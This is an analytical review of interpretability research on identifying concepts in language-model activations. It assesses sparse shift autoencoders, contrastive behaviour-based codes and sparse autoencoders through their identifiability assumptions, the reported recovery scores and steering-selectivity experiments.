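For any two concepts, a sparse shift autoencoder needs some pairs of inputs that differ in the first concept but not the second, and others that do the reverse. Ten concepts therefore give 90 conditions. With labels for a sample of input pairs, a researcher can count how many meet each condition.

A zero in this count is a warning, but no finite sample can prove that an event never happens. If formality never changes without topic in 300 randomly chosen pairs, the true rate is probably below 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A rate that low is nearly as much of a problem as zero, because mixing formality into the topic coordinate raises the expected number of non-zero entries by exactly the rate at which formality changes alone. If that rate is 0.01, the bound on non-zero entries must be accurate to within 0.01 to exclude the mixture.

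The same labels also show whether a concept has only two values, in which case the sparsest code may be an entangled one.

Counting works only for concepts that someone has labeled. For the rest, a second data set can help. Peng and colleagues note that no method could separate two features that always occur together in the training data. In their example, someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin one word for both. A corpus with trees in forests would show that the two are separate. When the researchers trained autoencoders on five collections of text, any two autoencoders shared between 26% and 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, the overlap was mostly 0% and at most 15%. Features that appear in more than one corpus are less likely to reflect concepts that happen to occur together in one of them.

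One-way dependence seems to be less of an obstacle for ordinary sparse autoencoders if they are large enough. Peng and colleagues tested three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, in which a narrow feature never occurs without a broader one. Autoencoders with about 65,000 or 131,000 coordinates recovered features best at every level. In some cases, the broad feature faded at medium sizes and returned at larger ones.

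### When a good fit proves little

The obvious test of the log-linear assumption is to check whether the predictor gives accurate class probabilities on held-out inputs. Whether this test can fail depends on the number of classes.

With m classes, the probabilities are determined by m − 1 log-ratios. If the code has m − 1 coordinates, a flexible encoder can output those log-ratios directly, and a linear predictor can then reproduce any probabilities. The refusal study has three classes and two coordinates, so held-out data cannot refute the assumption there. The income example has four classes and two coordinates, so the assumption restricts its three log-ratios to a plane.

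Even this restriction disappears when the labels are certain, because a single coordinate that records only the order of the classes can then predict them almost perfectly. The test is informative only with graded probabilities and more than d + 1 classes, which could come, for example, from asking the model several questions about each input.

Passing it would still not identify the concepts. Squires and Ravikumar give a small example of two models that fit the same data:

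- In the first, concept a occurs in three quarters of inputs and produces feature u two thirds of the time and feature v otherwise. Concept b occurs in the remaining inputs and always produces v.
- In the second, two equally common concepts each produce their own feature with certainty.

Both models predict that u and v are equally common, so more data of the same kind can't show which model is right. They differ in what v implies about the concept. When v appears, a and b are equally likely under the first model, while under the second v determines the concept. The first model treats part of the variation as noise, while the second attributes all of it to variation in the concepts.

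A nearly perfect fit may not be enough either. Two language models can have next-token probabilities that are close in KL divergence while their final-layer codes are far from linearly related. Nielsen and co-authors showed this in 2025, and Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. The exact theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that codes are nearly linearly related when the loss is small.

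InfoNCE has a similar problem. Nelson and colleagues note that its assumption about how partners differ can't be validated without the true concepts. A researcher could still find evidence against it by training a second model with an unrestricted similarity function. If the model with the chosen distance has a clearly higher held-out loss, and poor optimisation isn't the cause, then no code fits that distance. Equal losses would show only that some coordinates fit the distance, and these may not be the concepts.

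### Is a change in one concept enough?

Goyal and colleagues call their sparsity assumption unverifiable in the refusal study, where the true concepts are unknown, and say in their discussion that it is hard to check for a given data set or model. They also suggest that their refusal results show the assumption suits naturally occurring data.

That inference is weak, because the training objective rewards one-coordinate differences whether or not the concepts have them. A flexible encoder can place any three separable classes at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first and second classes then differ only in the first coordinate, and the second and third classes differ only in the second coordinate. A useful control would be to train on three classes with no plausible link to two concepts, such as short, medium and long prompts. If the resulting code looks just as well aligned, the alignment in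 the refusal study is little evidence about refusals.

The two halves of the assumption also need different evidence. Sufficiency has to hold only for some inputs, so one success establishes it. A researcher could rewrite a male accountant's biography as a woman's, changing nothing else, and check whether the probability of "yes" falls into the range for medium women. One failure would not disprove sufficiency, because another biography might succeed.

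The necessity assumption must hold for every input, so one counterexample refutes it. If changing only the accountant's age also moved him into that range, gender would not be the differentiating concept. Failing to find such a case in a thousand attempts would make the assumption more plausible but wouldn't prove it.

Both tests use named concepts and edited texts, which the method is meant to work without. Running them on a small sample could still help researchers decide whether to trust the method on the rest of the data.

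### Choosing the number of coordinates

All the guarantees in the table assume that the code has the right number of coordinates. For behaviour prediction, too few coordinates distort the code, and too many leave part of it unconstrained. Adding coordinates until the held-out loss stops improving can give the wrong number, because with near-certain labels the loss can be close to zero from the first coordinate onwards. This method would then find one concept even if there are two.

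For a sparse shift autoencoder, the activation differences can be checked more directly. If they are linear in the concepts that change, they span exactly as many dimensions as there are such concepts. A researcher could find this number without any training by counting the non-zero singular values of a matrix of differences, which equals the number of dimensions they span. But real differences also vary from word to word. Joshi and colleagues built sets of about 100 to 200 word pairs, and in a space of a few thousand dimensions, this variation alone could make every pair add a new dimension. A researcher would therefore have to look for a sharp drop in the singular values. A slow decline would be evidence that the differences involve more than a few concepts.

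Joshi and colleagues avoid the choice by using many spare coordinates. This lowered MCC but raised their measure of steering accuracy, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes in the activations.

The L1 norm allows a concept to split over two coordinates, and an uneven split could explain part of this. Suppose a concept changes by δ, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and two decoder columns both equal its direction. The encoder can output

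δ/2 + n and δ/2 − n,

where n varies between −½ and ½ from word to word and is uncorrelated with δ. The n cancels in the reconstruction, and the absolute values still add up to 1, so neither the error nor the L1 norm changes. But each coordinate's correlation with the concept can fall as low as 0.71. Both decoder columns still point in exactly the right direction, so steering with either one works. This accounts for a lower MCC without worse steering, though not for an improvement.

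Someone who only wants steering vectors may prefer a code that is too large, but the drop in MCC matters for an audit where gender is read from one coordinate.

### Why agreement between runs is not enough

When the true concepts are unknown, researchers often train the same model several times and compare the codes. Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that researchers can confuse when making such comparisons. A method has *statistical identifiability* if all its optimal codes agree with one another, up to a simple transformation and a small tolerance. It has *structural identifiability* if they also agree with the factors that generated the data.

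Agreement between runs is necessary for recovering the concepts, because two codes that each equal the concepts up to order and scale must also equal each other up to order and scale. Disagreement limits how closely both codes can match the concepts. If two matched coordinates have a correlation of 0.5, then for any given concept, at least one of them has a correlation of no more than 0.87 with it. Agreement isn't sufficient, because two runs can agree perfectly on the same wrong code.

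Independent component analysis, for example, can give consistent results without recovering the concepts. Nelson and colleagues prove, without strong assumptions about how the data arose, that if a model's codes nearly agree across runs up to a linear map, applying this analysis makes them nearly agree up to order and sign. But the analysis always returns uncorrelated coordinates, so if gender and occupation have a correlation of 0.5, no run can return both, however well the runs agree. MCC might still be high, since uncorrelated coordinates can score up to 0.97 on these two concepts.

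Nelson and colleagues get from agreement to the true factors by also assuming, roughly, that the process generating the data doesn't distort distances much. They report that an ordinary autoencoder followed by independent component analysis competes with the best methods on synthetic benchmarks. In a large model of cell images, the same method separated biological variation from differences between laboratory batches. These results suggest that the assumption is sometimes reasonable, but checking them required known factors, which interpretability researchers usually lack.

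Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that even if a sparse autoencoder learns the same decoder in every training run, its codes can differ between runs. For example, suppose the decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and each input can have at most two active coordinates. The activation vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two directions, and also 1.41 times the third. One run could therefore encode it as the first two concepts and another as the third. Earlier work often compared only decoder directions, which would miss this difference.

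They then give a condition under which the codes do nearly agree. Let D be the matrix of decoder directions. For some small δ, every code z that uses only coordinates active in either of two observed inputs must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

For two directions of length one, δ is the absolute value of their cosine similarity, so the condition requires concepts that occur in the data to have clearly different directions. The example above fails because the code (1, 1, −1.41) has length 2 but decodes to almost zero. The classical version of the condition covers every possible combination of coordinates, of which there are more than 10¹⁰⁸ when 32 of 32,000 coordinates are active at a time. Restricting the condition to combinations seen in the data makes it measurable. The result also requires the combinations to vary enough that no two coordinates always occur together.

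Nelson and colleagues report that dictionaries learned in practice approximately meet this condition. They also changed the standard sparse autoencoder design. For example, they kept the entries with the largest absolute values, so that one coordinate can represent both a direction and its opposite. Their two versions reconstructed activations more accurately than standard sparse autoencoders and gave more consistent results across runs.

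Joshi and colleagues doubt that conditions of this kind hold for language models, because related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness may have similar directions. Their doubt could be justified even if a learned dictionary's directions are well separated, because the dictionary may have merged concepts whose true directions are close, and every run may merge them in the same way.

Reported scores can hide the difference between agreement and recovery, because Joshi and colleagues use MCC to measure both.

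Agreement between runs is stronger evidence when the runs differ in more than their random seed. If gender and occupation are positively correlated in one collection of biographies and negatively correlated in another, a coordinate that blends them and fits the first collection is unlikely to fit the second. A coordinate found in both is therefore a better candidate for a concept than one found in the same texts with five different seeds.

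## How well are known concepts recovered in experiments?

Separate training runs can produce the same wrong code, so the direct test of recovery is to compare a code with known concepts. Goyal and colleagues did this first with artificial data and then with real biographies and simulated answers. They also studied real refusals, for which nobody knows the true concepts. Joshi and colleagues tested the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) on word pairs and on natural text with concept labels.

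### Two or three synthetic concepts

For the artificial data, Goyal and colleagues drew 20,000 vectors of two or three Gaussian concepts and divided them into behaviour classes. With two concepts, the classes have the same layout as in the income example. A *mixing function* then turned each concept vector into an observation x. They used three such functions, which for two concepts are:

- *Linear*: x = (2z₁, 5z₂, z₁ + z₂, 2z₁ + z₂, −z₁ + 4z₂, 3z₁ − 2z₂)
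- *Nonlinear and sparse*, with one concept per entry: x = (z₁, 2z₁ + 3z₁², 4z₂, 2z₂² + z₂³, 6 sin z₁, −2 cos z₂)
- *Nonlinear and non-sparse*: x = (z₁z₂, z₁ + 3z₂, z₁²z₂, z₁z₂³, 2z₁ + z₂, 2z₁z₂²)

A small autoencoder trained on x supplied the activations in place of the language model. The researchers compared their objective with two baselines that have no contrastive term. One only reconstructs x, and the other also predicts the behaviour class. Each table cell gives the MCC, then the disentanglement score.

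| Concepts | Mixing function | Reconstruction | Reconstruction and prediction | Contrastive objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Linear | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 0.21 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| 2 | Nonlinear, sparse | 0.81 / 0.24 | 0.72 / 0.00 | 0.91 / 0.97 |
| 2 | Nonlinear, non-sparse | 0.67 / 0.00 | 0.76 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.90 |
| 3 | Linear | 0.77 / 0.34 | 0.65 / 0.23 | 0.94 / 0.99 |
| 3 | Nonlinear, sparse | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.54 | 0.90 / 0.92 |
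| 3 | Nonlinear, non-sparse | 0.78 / 0.51 | 0.86 / 0.54 | 0.89 / 0.89 |

The contrastive objective's MCC ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for the baselines. Informativeness was 1.0 everywhere except for one baseline at 0.87, so nearly all the codes contained the concepts and differed mainly in how the concepts were arranged. In the last row, the MCCs were almost equal but the disentanglement scores were 0.54 and 0.89, so the contrastive term had an effect there that MCC barely reflects.

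All but one of the nonlinear functions can be undone linearly. The sparse one includes z₁ and 4z₂ as separate entries. The non-sparse one for two concepts includes z₁ + 3z₂ and 2z₁ + z₂, and a linear encoder could compute both concepts from these. The exception is the non-sparse function for three concepts, where the contrastive objective scored lowest. The autoencoder in between may distort the functions' entries, so the task isn't trivial, but it's a mild test of nonlinear recovery.

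As explained earlier, the theorem can't account for good recovery on the income layout when the concepts are continuous. The high scores are therefore evidence that the training procedure works, perhaps because it averages over inputs instead of using only the best pair.

### Real biographies, simulated answers

The second experiment used 20,000 biographies from BiasBios, a data set with gender and occupation labels. Goyal and colleagues used 70% for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for testing. They simulated the four income classes from the labels, as described earlier. They took activations from three language models: DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, and Qwen-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each more than 100 times larger.

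| Model | Training | MCC | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Reconstruction | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT | Reconstruction and prediction | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| DistilBERT | Contrastive objective | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-7B | Reconstruction | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-7B | Reconstruction and prediction | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
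| Qwen-7B | Contrastive objective | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reconstruction | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reconstruction and prediction | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Contrastive objective | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The contrastive objective scores much higher than the baselines on disentanglement for all three models. Unlike in the synthetic tests, it also scores higher on informativeness. Rotating the axes can't raise informativeness, so the baselines must have lost some information about the concepts.

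The baselines may have recorded little more than the behaviour class. Occupation level can always be inferred from the class, but gender can be inferred only for people in medium-income occupations. If all groups are equally common, a code that records only the class predicts occupation perfectly and gender for two thirds of people, including correct guesses. The average is 0.83, close to the stronger baseline's score of 0.83 to 0.85. With the contrastive objective, informativeness is at least 0.97. If this is again the average of two accuracies, the code predicts gender for at least 94% of people, including many whose gender can't be inferred from their class.

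One reason for this is the contrastive loss. If the code put everyone in a class at the same point, medium men and medium women would differ in one coordinate, and any other point that differs from both in one coordinate would lie on the line through them. All four classes would then lie on that line, violating the span requirement. The high and low classes therefore have to spread out, with some members lining up with the medium men and others with the medium women. Gender is an obvious difference in the text for the encoder to use.

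The contrastive term seems to extend the gender coordinate to people whose simulated answer doesn't depend on gender. That would be useful for an audit, and I think it is the experiment's most encouraging result.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive term. Both baselines reconstruct their input, while Goyal and colleagues' objective has no reconstruction term. With only two coordinates per biography, storing information for reconstruction leaves less room for information useful for prediction. A baseline trained on prediction alone would show more clearly how much the contrastive term adds.

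Even the best MCC is well below 1, which may have causes other than mixed concepts. MCC measures linear correlation, so it also drops when a coordinate spaces the three occupation levels unevenly. If the levels are equally common, a coordinate that follows only occupation and keeps the levels in order can have a correlation as low as about 0.87. Variation among people with the same gender and occupation level also lowers the score.

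Goyal and colleagues tested significance by dividing the test data into five parts and running t-tests on the scores. This accounts for chance differences between test biographies but not for those between training runs, which can matter a lot for disentanglement. DistilBERT's lead of 0.04 over Llama in MCC could therefore easily be noise, though the gap between 0.05 and 0.86 in Llama's disentanglement is much less likely to be.

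A bigger concern is that Goyal and colleagues used the concept labels to choose the settings. They searched over bottlenecks with 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers and widths of 64, 128, 256 or 512, but don't report how much the scores varied across these 16 combinations. The results show that the method can produce good codes, but not how often it would do so for someone without labels.

### Is the comparison with sparse autoencoders fair?

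Goyal and colleagues also scored sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from LlamaScope, a public collection trained on Llama-3.1-8B. They used two SAEs for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. Since only two concepts matter here, they had to decide which features to score, and tried three approaches:

| Features scored | Average disentanglement, 32,000 features | Best layer, 32,000 features | Best layer, 128,000 features |
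|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| The two that best predict the behaviour class | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| The one that best predicts each concept | – | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The highest disentanglement score for a pair of SAE features is 0.76, compared with 0.86 for the contrastive objective on the same model. The full set of features averages 0.95 in informativeness, so the SAEs represent gender and occupation. But the pair that scored 0.76 has an informativeness of only 0.62, so it misses much of the information in the full set. When the researchers added features until informativeness reached 0.95, disentanglement averaged 0.41 and never exceeded 0.46.

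The comparison favours the contrastive method in several ways. The SAEs were trained without the behaviour labels, which contain a lot of information about the concepts. For example, distinguishing medium men from medium women is gender classification with correct labels. Someone who knew what the classes meant could train an ordinary probe on those two groups and use it on everyone else. The contrastive method also trains on these classes, though without being given their meanings.

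Occupation level is also hard to capture in a single SAE feature, since an SAE may have separate features for lawyers and doctors and need not combine them into one for high-income occupations. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the SAE features are finer-grained than the two concepts. If so, the low scores reflect a difference in granularity more than a failure to separate concepts. Their method is meant to find concepts at the level that matters for a behaviour, which is an advantage when the behaviour is known in advance.

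The SAEs also had some advantages. In the third approach, the researchers used the concept labels to select features and reported the best of 32 layers, but no pair of features matched the contrastive code. I think one or two features from a public SAE are a poor substitute for an encoder trained on the behaviour in question. We can't tell from this comparison whether the contrastive term beats an SAE that gets the same labels. Training a small encoder on the SAE features to predict the four classes would be a better test, and would also make the choice of settings fairer between the two methods.

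### Refusals without known concepts

For the refusal study, Goyal and colleagues collected 500 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 500 that look harmful but aren't. A question about how to kill a computer process would fit the third set. They trained the two-coordinate code for Llama-3.1-8B using only the three classes of refusal probability described earlier, without information about which set each prompt came from.

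Goyal and colleagues report their results as plots of the code for harmful, falsely alarming and harmless prompts. The baseline that predicts the class separates the three sets, but neighbouring sets differ in both coordinates. With the contrastive objective, neighbouring sets differ mainly in one coordinate. The researchers interpret the first coordinate as harmfulness and the second as topic. Under this interpretation, harmful and falsely alarming prompts share a topic but differ in harmfulness, while falsely alarming and harmless prompts differ in topic. The researchers found a similar arrangement in Qwen-7B.

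This interpretation is plausible, but the study provides little evidence for it. As noted earlier, the loss rewards this L-shaped arrangement for almost any three classes. The separation of the three sets is also less surprising if the probability of refusal is mostly high for harmful prompts, medium for falsely alarming ones and low for harmless ones, because predicting the class is then nearly the same as predicting the set. Goyal and colleagues don't report how closely the classes match the sets.

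The second coordinate might also represent something other than topic. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and the falsely alarming ones come from OR-Bench, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. The prompts in the two collections may differ in length or style as well as topic.

The training data contain no harmful requests that avoid alarming topics or words, so one could use such requests to test the proposed meanings of the coordinates. If the coordinates represent harmfulness and topic, these requests should fall in the empty fourth corner.

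Reusing the bottleneck settings from the biographies avoids tuning them on the refusal plots. But anyone applying the method this way needs a labelled data set, and has to hope that the settings that work best on it also work on the new data. In their NeurIPS abstract, Goyal and colleagues claim recovery of the true concepts only for the synthetic and semi-synthetic data, and present the refusal study as an illustration.

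### Recovery with sparse shift autoencoders

Joshi and colleagues evaluated SSAEs on the final-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. They compared them with a public SAE for each model and with linear probes trained on the concept labels. The first four data sets below each contain about 100 to 200 word pairs. The others use natural text. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of truthful answers, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The scores are MCCs.

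| Data | Gemma: SSAE | Gemma: public SAE | Gemma: probe | Pythia: SSAE | Pythia: public SAE | Pythia: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Gender and language | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
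| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The SSAE's largest lead over a public SAE is on the correlated concepts in Gemma, where it scored 0.90 and GemmaScope scored 0.58. Each pair in this data set changes either between English and French or between English and German. The correlation seems to be between the concepts' directions in the activations, which probably overlap because both changes involve English. No pair is meant to change both concepts, so the data set favours a method that looks for sparse shifts.

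In Pythia, the SSAE's lead over the public SAE shrinks to almost nothing, 0.71 to 0.70. The SAEs that Joshi and colleagues trained themselves did worse on the correlated concepts in both models, scoring at most 0.55. The SSAE therefore consistently outperforms those SAEs, but its advantage over public SAEs depends on the model.

Most of the other word-pair results provide little evidence about whether the method separates concepts. In the language and gender sets, only one concept changes, so there is no other concept to separate it from. The MCC then measures how closely the best coordinate correlates with that concept. It can also be high partly by chance, because the code has as many coordinates as the activations. With 100 samples, the best of 2,000 coordinates of random noise would have a correlation of about 0.36 with a given concept.

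SSAEs reached an MCC of 0.99 on both word-pair sets with two concepts when the code had the size that the theorem requires, which is the clearest support for the theory. For gender and language, an entangled code could be exactly as sparse as the correct one, as noted earlier, but its MCC would be about 0.75 if changes in each direction are equally common. So if the 0.99 was measured against the concept labels, and not between training runs, training found the correct code anyway.

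On natural text, the SSAE and GemmaScope nearly tied on TruthfulQA and refusal, and the public SAE for Pythia did better than the SSAE on sycophancy. The probes did much better on sycophancy and biographies in both models, and on refusal in Gemma. Since a probe is only a linear function of the activations, its success means that the activations contained the information but the SSAE did not put it in one coordinate. On TruthfulQA, the probe was hardly better than the SSAE, so the activations or the labels may be the limit there.

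The biography scores for SSAEs also varied widely in Gemma, averaging 0.82 with a spread of 0.21. If this is the standard deviation across five random seeds, it could come from four runs at about 0.93 and one at 0.40. Someone who trained a single SSAE could easily get a poor score. This is another reason to want repeated runs from Goyal and colleagues, who used the same collection of biographies. Their scores can't be compared directly with those of Joshi and colleagues, though, because the language models, training labels and code sizes differ.

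### Cases that remain untested

All these experiments involve few concepts. Goyal and colleagues used two or three, and the data sets that Joshi and colleagues list have one or two. Joshi and colleagues also mention a data set with 135 concepts, of which up to three change in each pair. They say that the SSAE remained reasonably disentangled when its code was too large, but their tables give no scores for this data set. More concepts would probably make matching much harder for the contrastive objective, since five random partners would rarely include one that differs in a single concept.

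Neither group deliberately broke a central assumption about which concepts change. Goyal and colleagues designed their synthetic classes so that every concept was the differentiating concept for some pair. Because the behaviour was simulated, they could easily have used the same biographies with an answer of yes only for men in high-income occupations, so that no single concept differentiated the classes. If recovery then failed, that would be evidence that the assumption explains the original success; otherwise, something else would have to explain it. A similar test for SSAEs would use pairs in which language changes only when gender does.

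The most important missing experiment would test real model behaviour where the concepts are known. The answers about the biographies were simulated, and the concepts behind the real refusals are unknown. A real model's answer to the income question might also depend on age, employer or writing style, and might not fall neatly into four classes. BiasBios has labels for gender and occupation, so researchers could ask Llama the question about the same 20,000 people, group its answers and compute the same scores.

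The developers of the two methods produced all the scores above, so the independent test by Mueller and colleagues is a useful check.

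## Does changing a recovered coordinate change only its concept?

The scores so far measure how well a coordinate tracks a concept. An auditor who wants to know how gender affects a model's answers also needs control, meaning the ability to alter gender in the activations and nothing else. A coordinate can track gender well without giving that control, because changing it may leave gender as it was or alter other concepts too.

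### From decoder column to steering vector

Joshi and colleagues define a *steering function* for a concept as one that turns the activations of any text into those of the same text with that concept changed by a fixed amount. For example, a steering function for language could turn the activations of an English sentence into those of its French translation. If activations are linear in the concepts, so that g(x) = Az, the function only has to add a multiple of a_k, the column of A for concept k.

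A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) provides this vector through its decoder. As shown earlier, if the code is Mδ, the decoder is A_V M⁻¹. When M only reorders and rescales the concepts, so does M⁻¹, and each decoder column equals λa_k for some concept k and some non-zero number λ. Adding that column to the activations gives

Az + λa_k = A(z + λe_k),

where e_k has a one in position k and zeros elsewhere. These are the activations of a text whose concept k is higher by λ and whose other concepts are the same. The theorem doesn't tell researchers which concept that is, but they can add each column in turn and read what the model writes.

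Linear identifiability doesn't guarantee that changing a recovered coordinate changes only its concept. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, the first decoder column is 0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂, so adding it raises both gender and occupation. In general, each column can change every concept. Joshi and colleagues point out that undoing the mixture requires, for each concept, pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. But under linear encoding, the activation difference of such a pair is already a steering vector, so the autoencoder would add little.

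The method of Goyal and colleagues has an encoder and a behaviour predictor but no decoder back to the activations. We can use the encoder's output code to tell that two biographies differ in gender, but not to work out how to edit the activations of one to match the other. Suppose gender has the direction (1, 1, 0) and the encoder computes the gender coordinate from the first entry alone. Adding (1, 0, 0) changes that coordinate exactly as a real change in gender would, but it does not affect a later layer that uses only the second entry. With thousands of activation entries and two code coordinates, many different edits have the same effect on the code. For this reason, Joshi and colleagues list the lack of steering vectors as a limitation of the method.

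### Steering with the SSAE

Joshi and colleagues first tested their vectors against held-out pairs that differ in one concept. They report that codes with a higher MCC generally gave more accurate steering, as measured by cosine similarity. The SSAE's advantage was clearest on the two sets of word pairs with two concepts.

The paper defines the score as the similarity between the steering vector and the true activation difference, but its presentation of the results describes comparing steered activations with target activations. The second test would be much easier to score well on. If a change is a third as long as the original activation vector and perpendicular to it, the original already has a similarity of 0.95 to the target without any steering. Even on the stricter first test, a steering vector that mixes in a second, perpendicular concept at 30% of the strength of the intended one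 scores 0.96.

In the next test, they learned an English-to-French vector from words for occupations and applied it to words for household objects. The SSAE's vectors transferred well, while those of ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than simple baselines. This is evidence that the SSAE's vector wasn't specific to occupations, though both vocabularies consist of single words.

They also tried other layers, using Llama-3.1-8B. Similarity was highest at the last of its 32 layers and nearly as high around layers 13 to 15, but lower in between. So finding a good steering vector at one layer doesn't mean the next layer has an equally good one.

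For generated text, the researchers trained an SSAE on biographies and used the gender labels to find the decoder column most correlated with gender. They added this vector to the last layer of Gemma-2-2B while the model continued prompts about professions that men dominate. At a strength of 1.0, the SSAE vector shifted the pronouns towards "she" and "her", while the vector from GemmaScope, the public SAE, needed more strength. Only the final conversion to token scores follows the last layer, so a vector can succeed in this test just by making those pronouns more likely.

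The printed samples also differ in topic, which the pronoun count does not measure. For the prompt "The CEO of the tech startup announced", the three unsteered continuations are about a temporary shutdown, job cuts and a plan for healthcare. In nine of the twelve steered continuations, the CEO resigns, retires or otherwise leaves. The vector may have changed more than gender, but grammar could also explain the departures, since a resignation is a natural way to continue "The CEO announced her". Starting the unsteered continuations with "her" or "his" would help separate these explanations.

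Joshi and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't claim that SSAEs always outperform SAEs. They designed the experiments to check the identifiability results and left out large benchmarks. They ask for tests on more complex data and harder tasks before anyone relies on the method for AI safety.

### A test with four concepts

Most of these tests check whether a vector changes its target, but few check what else it changes. Mueller and colleagues studied both questions in a paper released in December 2025 and later revised. Two of its six authors, Joshi and Sridhar, helped develop the SSAE, so the study isn't fully independent. But it compares the SSAE with several other methods and reports results unfavourable to the SSAE.

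They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each with four labels:

- *voice*: active or passive
- *tense*: present or past
- *sentiment*: positive, neutral or negative
- *domain*: news, science, fantasy or other

For example, the sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. To correlate sentiment with topic, the researchers made positive sentences more common among those about science, raising the correlation in steps up to 1.0. They did this only in the training data, so a code that mixes the two concepts would do worse on the uncorrelated test sentences.

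They trained three kinds of SAE and an SSAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. *ReLU* SAEs use the usual L1 penalty, *Top-K* SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest entries, and *SpADE* SAEs allow for concepts with more irregular shapes. For comparison, they included public SAEs, an untrained SAE, the raw activations, and linear probes trained on the labels.

The probes had the highest MCC until the correlation reached about 0.9, so labels are still better for someone who knows which concepts to look for. Among the methods without labels, the SSAE was best or close to best. It beat the public SAE in Pythia but not in Gemma. Its MCC stayed level up to a correlation of 1.0, while the probes and SpADE were stable only up to 0.5.

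The SSAE's theory can't predict this stability at a correlation of 1.0, although Mueller and colleagues write that it does. If sentences are positive exactly when they are about science, the two concepts always change together, which the SSAE's assumptions rule out. The variety of the sentences may explain the result instead, because the adjectives that convey sentiment and the nouns that convey domain still vary separately even when the labels coincide.

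All the SAEs and the SSAE scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most coordinates responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many coordinates. When a probe could use only a limited number of coordinates, its performance generally levelled off at about ten. The SSAE and the Top-K SAE did best for any given number of coordinates, while the ReLU SAE was still improving at 50.

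### Steering one concept and measuring the rest

These scores suggested that most coordinates respond to one concept, so Mueller and colleagues expected that changing a coordinate would mainly affect that concept, or perhaps not affect it enough. For each of the eleven concept values, such as past tense, they chose the coordinate most correlated with it, set that coordinate to five times its maximum in the training data, and decoded the result. They added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, so that reconstruction errors wouldn't count as effects of changing the coordinate. They then used linear probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept value.

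*Selectivity* divides the change in the intended value by the summed changes in all values of the other concepts. *Independence* divides the same change by the summed changes in that value when the other concepts are steered. As a vector approaches perfect selectivity, its selectivity score grows without limit. A score of 1 means the unintended changes add up to as much as the intended one. The table gives the mean score, with the highest score for any single concept value in brackets.

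| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: independence | Gemma: selectivity | Gemma: independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.29 (0.52) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.76 (1.25) |
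| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.50 (1.67) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.72 (1.21) |

Steering usually raised its target but also moved other concepts. A domain coordinate has seven unrelated values and a tense coordinate has nine, so a selectivity of 0.36 means that the average unrelated value moved about 30% to 40% as much as the intended one. The Top-K SAE had higher mean selectivity than the SSAE in all four comparisons, even though only the SSAE has a guarantee. Some of the SSAE's best scores are higher, so it may have isolated a few concepts well.

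The comparison is uneven because the SSAE was trained on the final layer and the other SAEs on a middle layer. Mueller and colleagues kept this difference because the other SAEs had done worse on the final layer in pilot tests.

They also tested whether two steering operations interfere with each other by steering two coordinates together and comparing the result with the sum of the separate effects. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for all three autoencoders. The effects of two vectors can therefore add up even when each vector changes several concepts.

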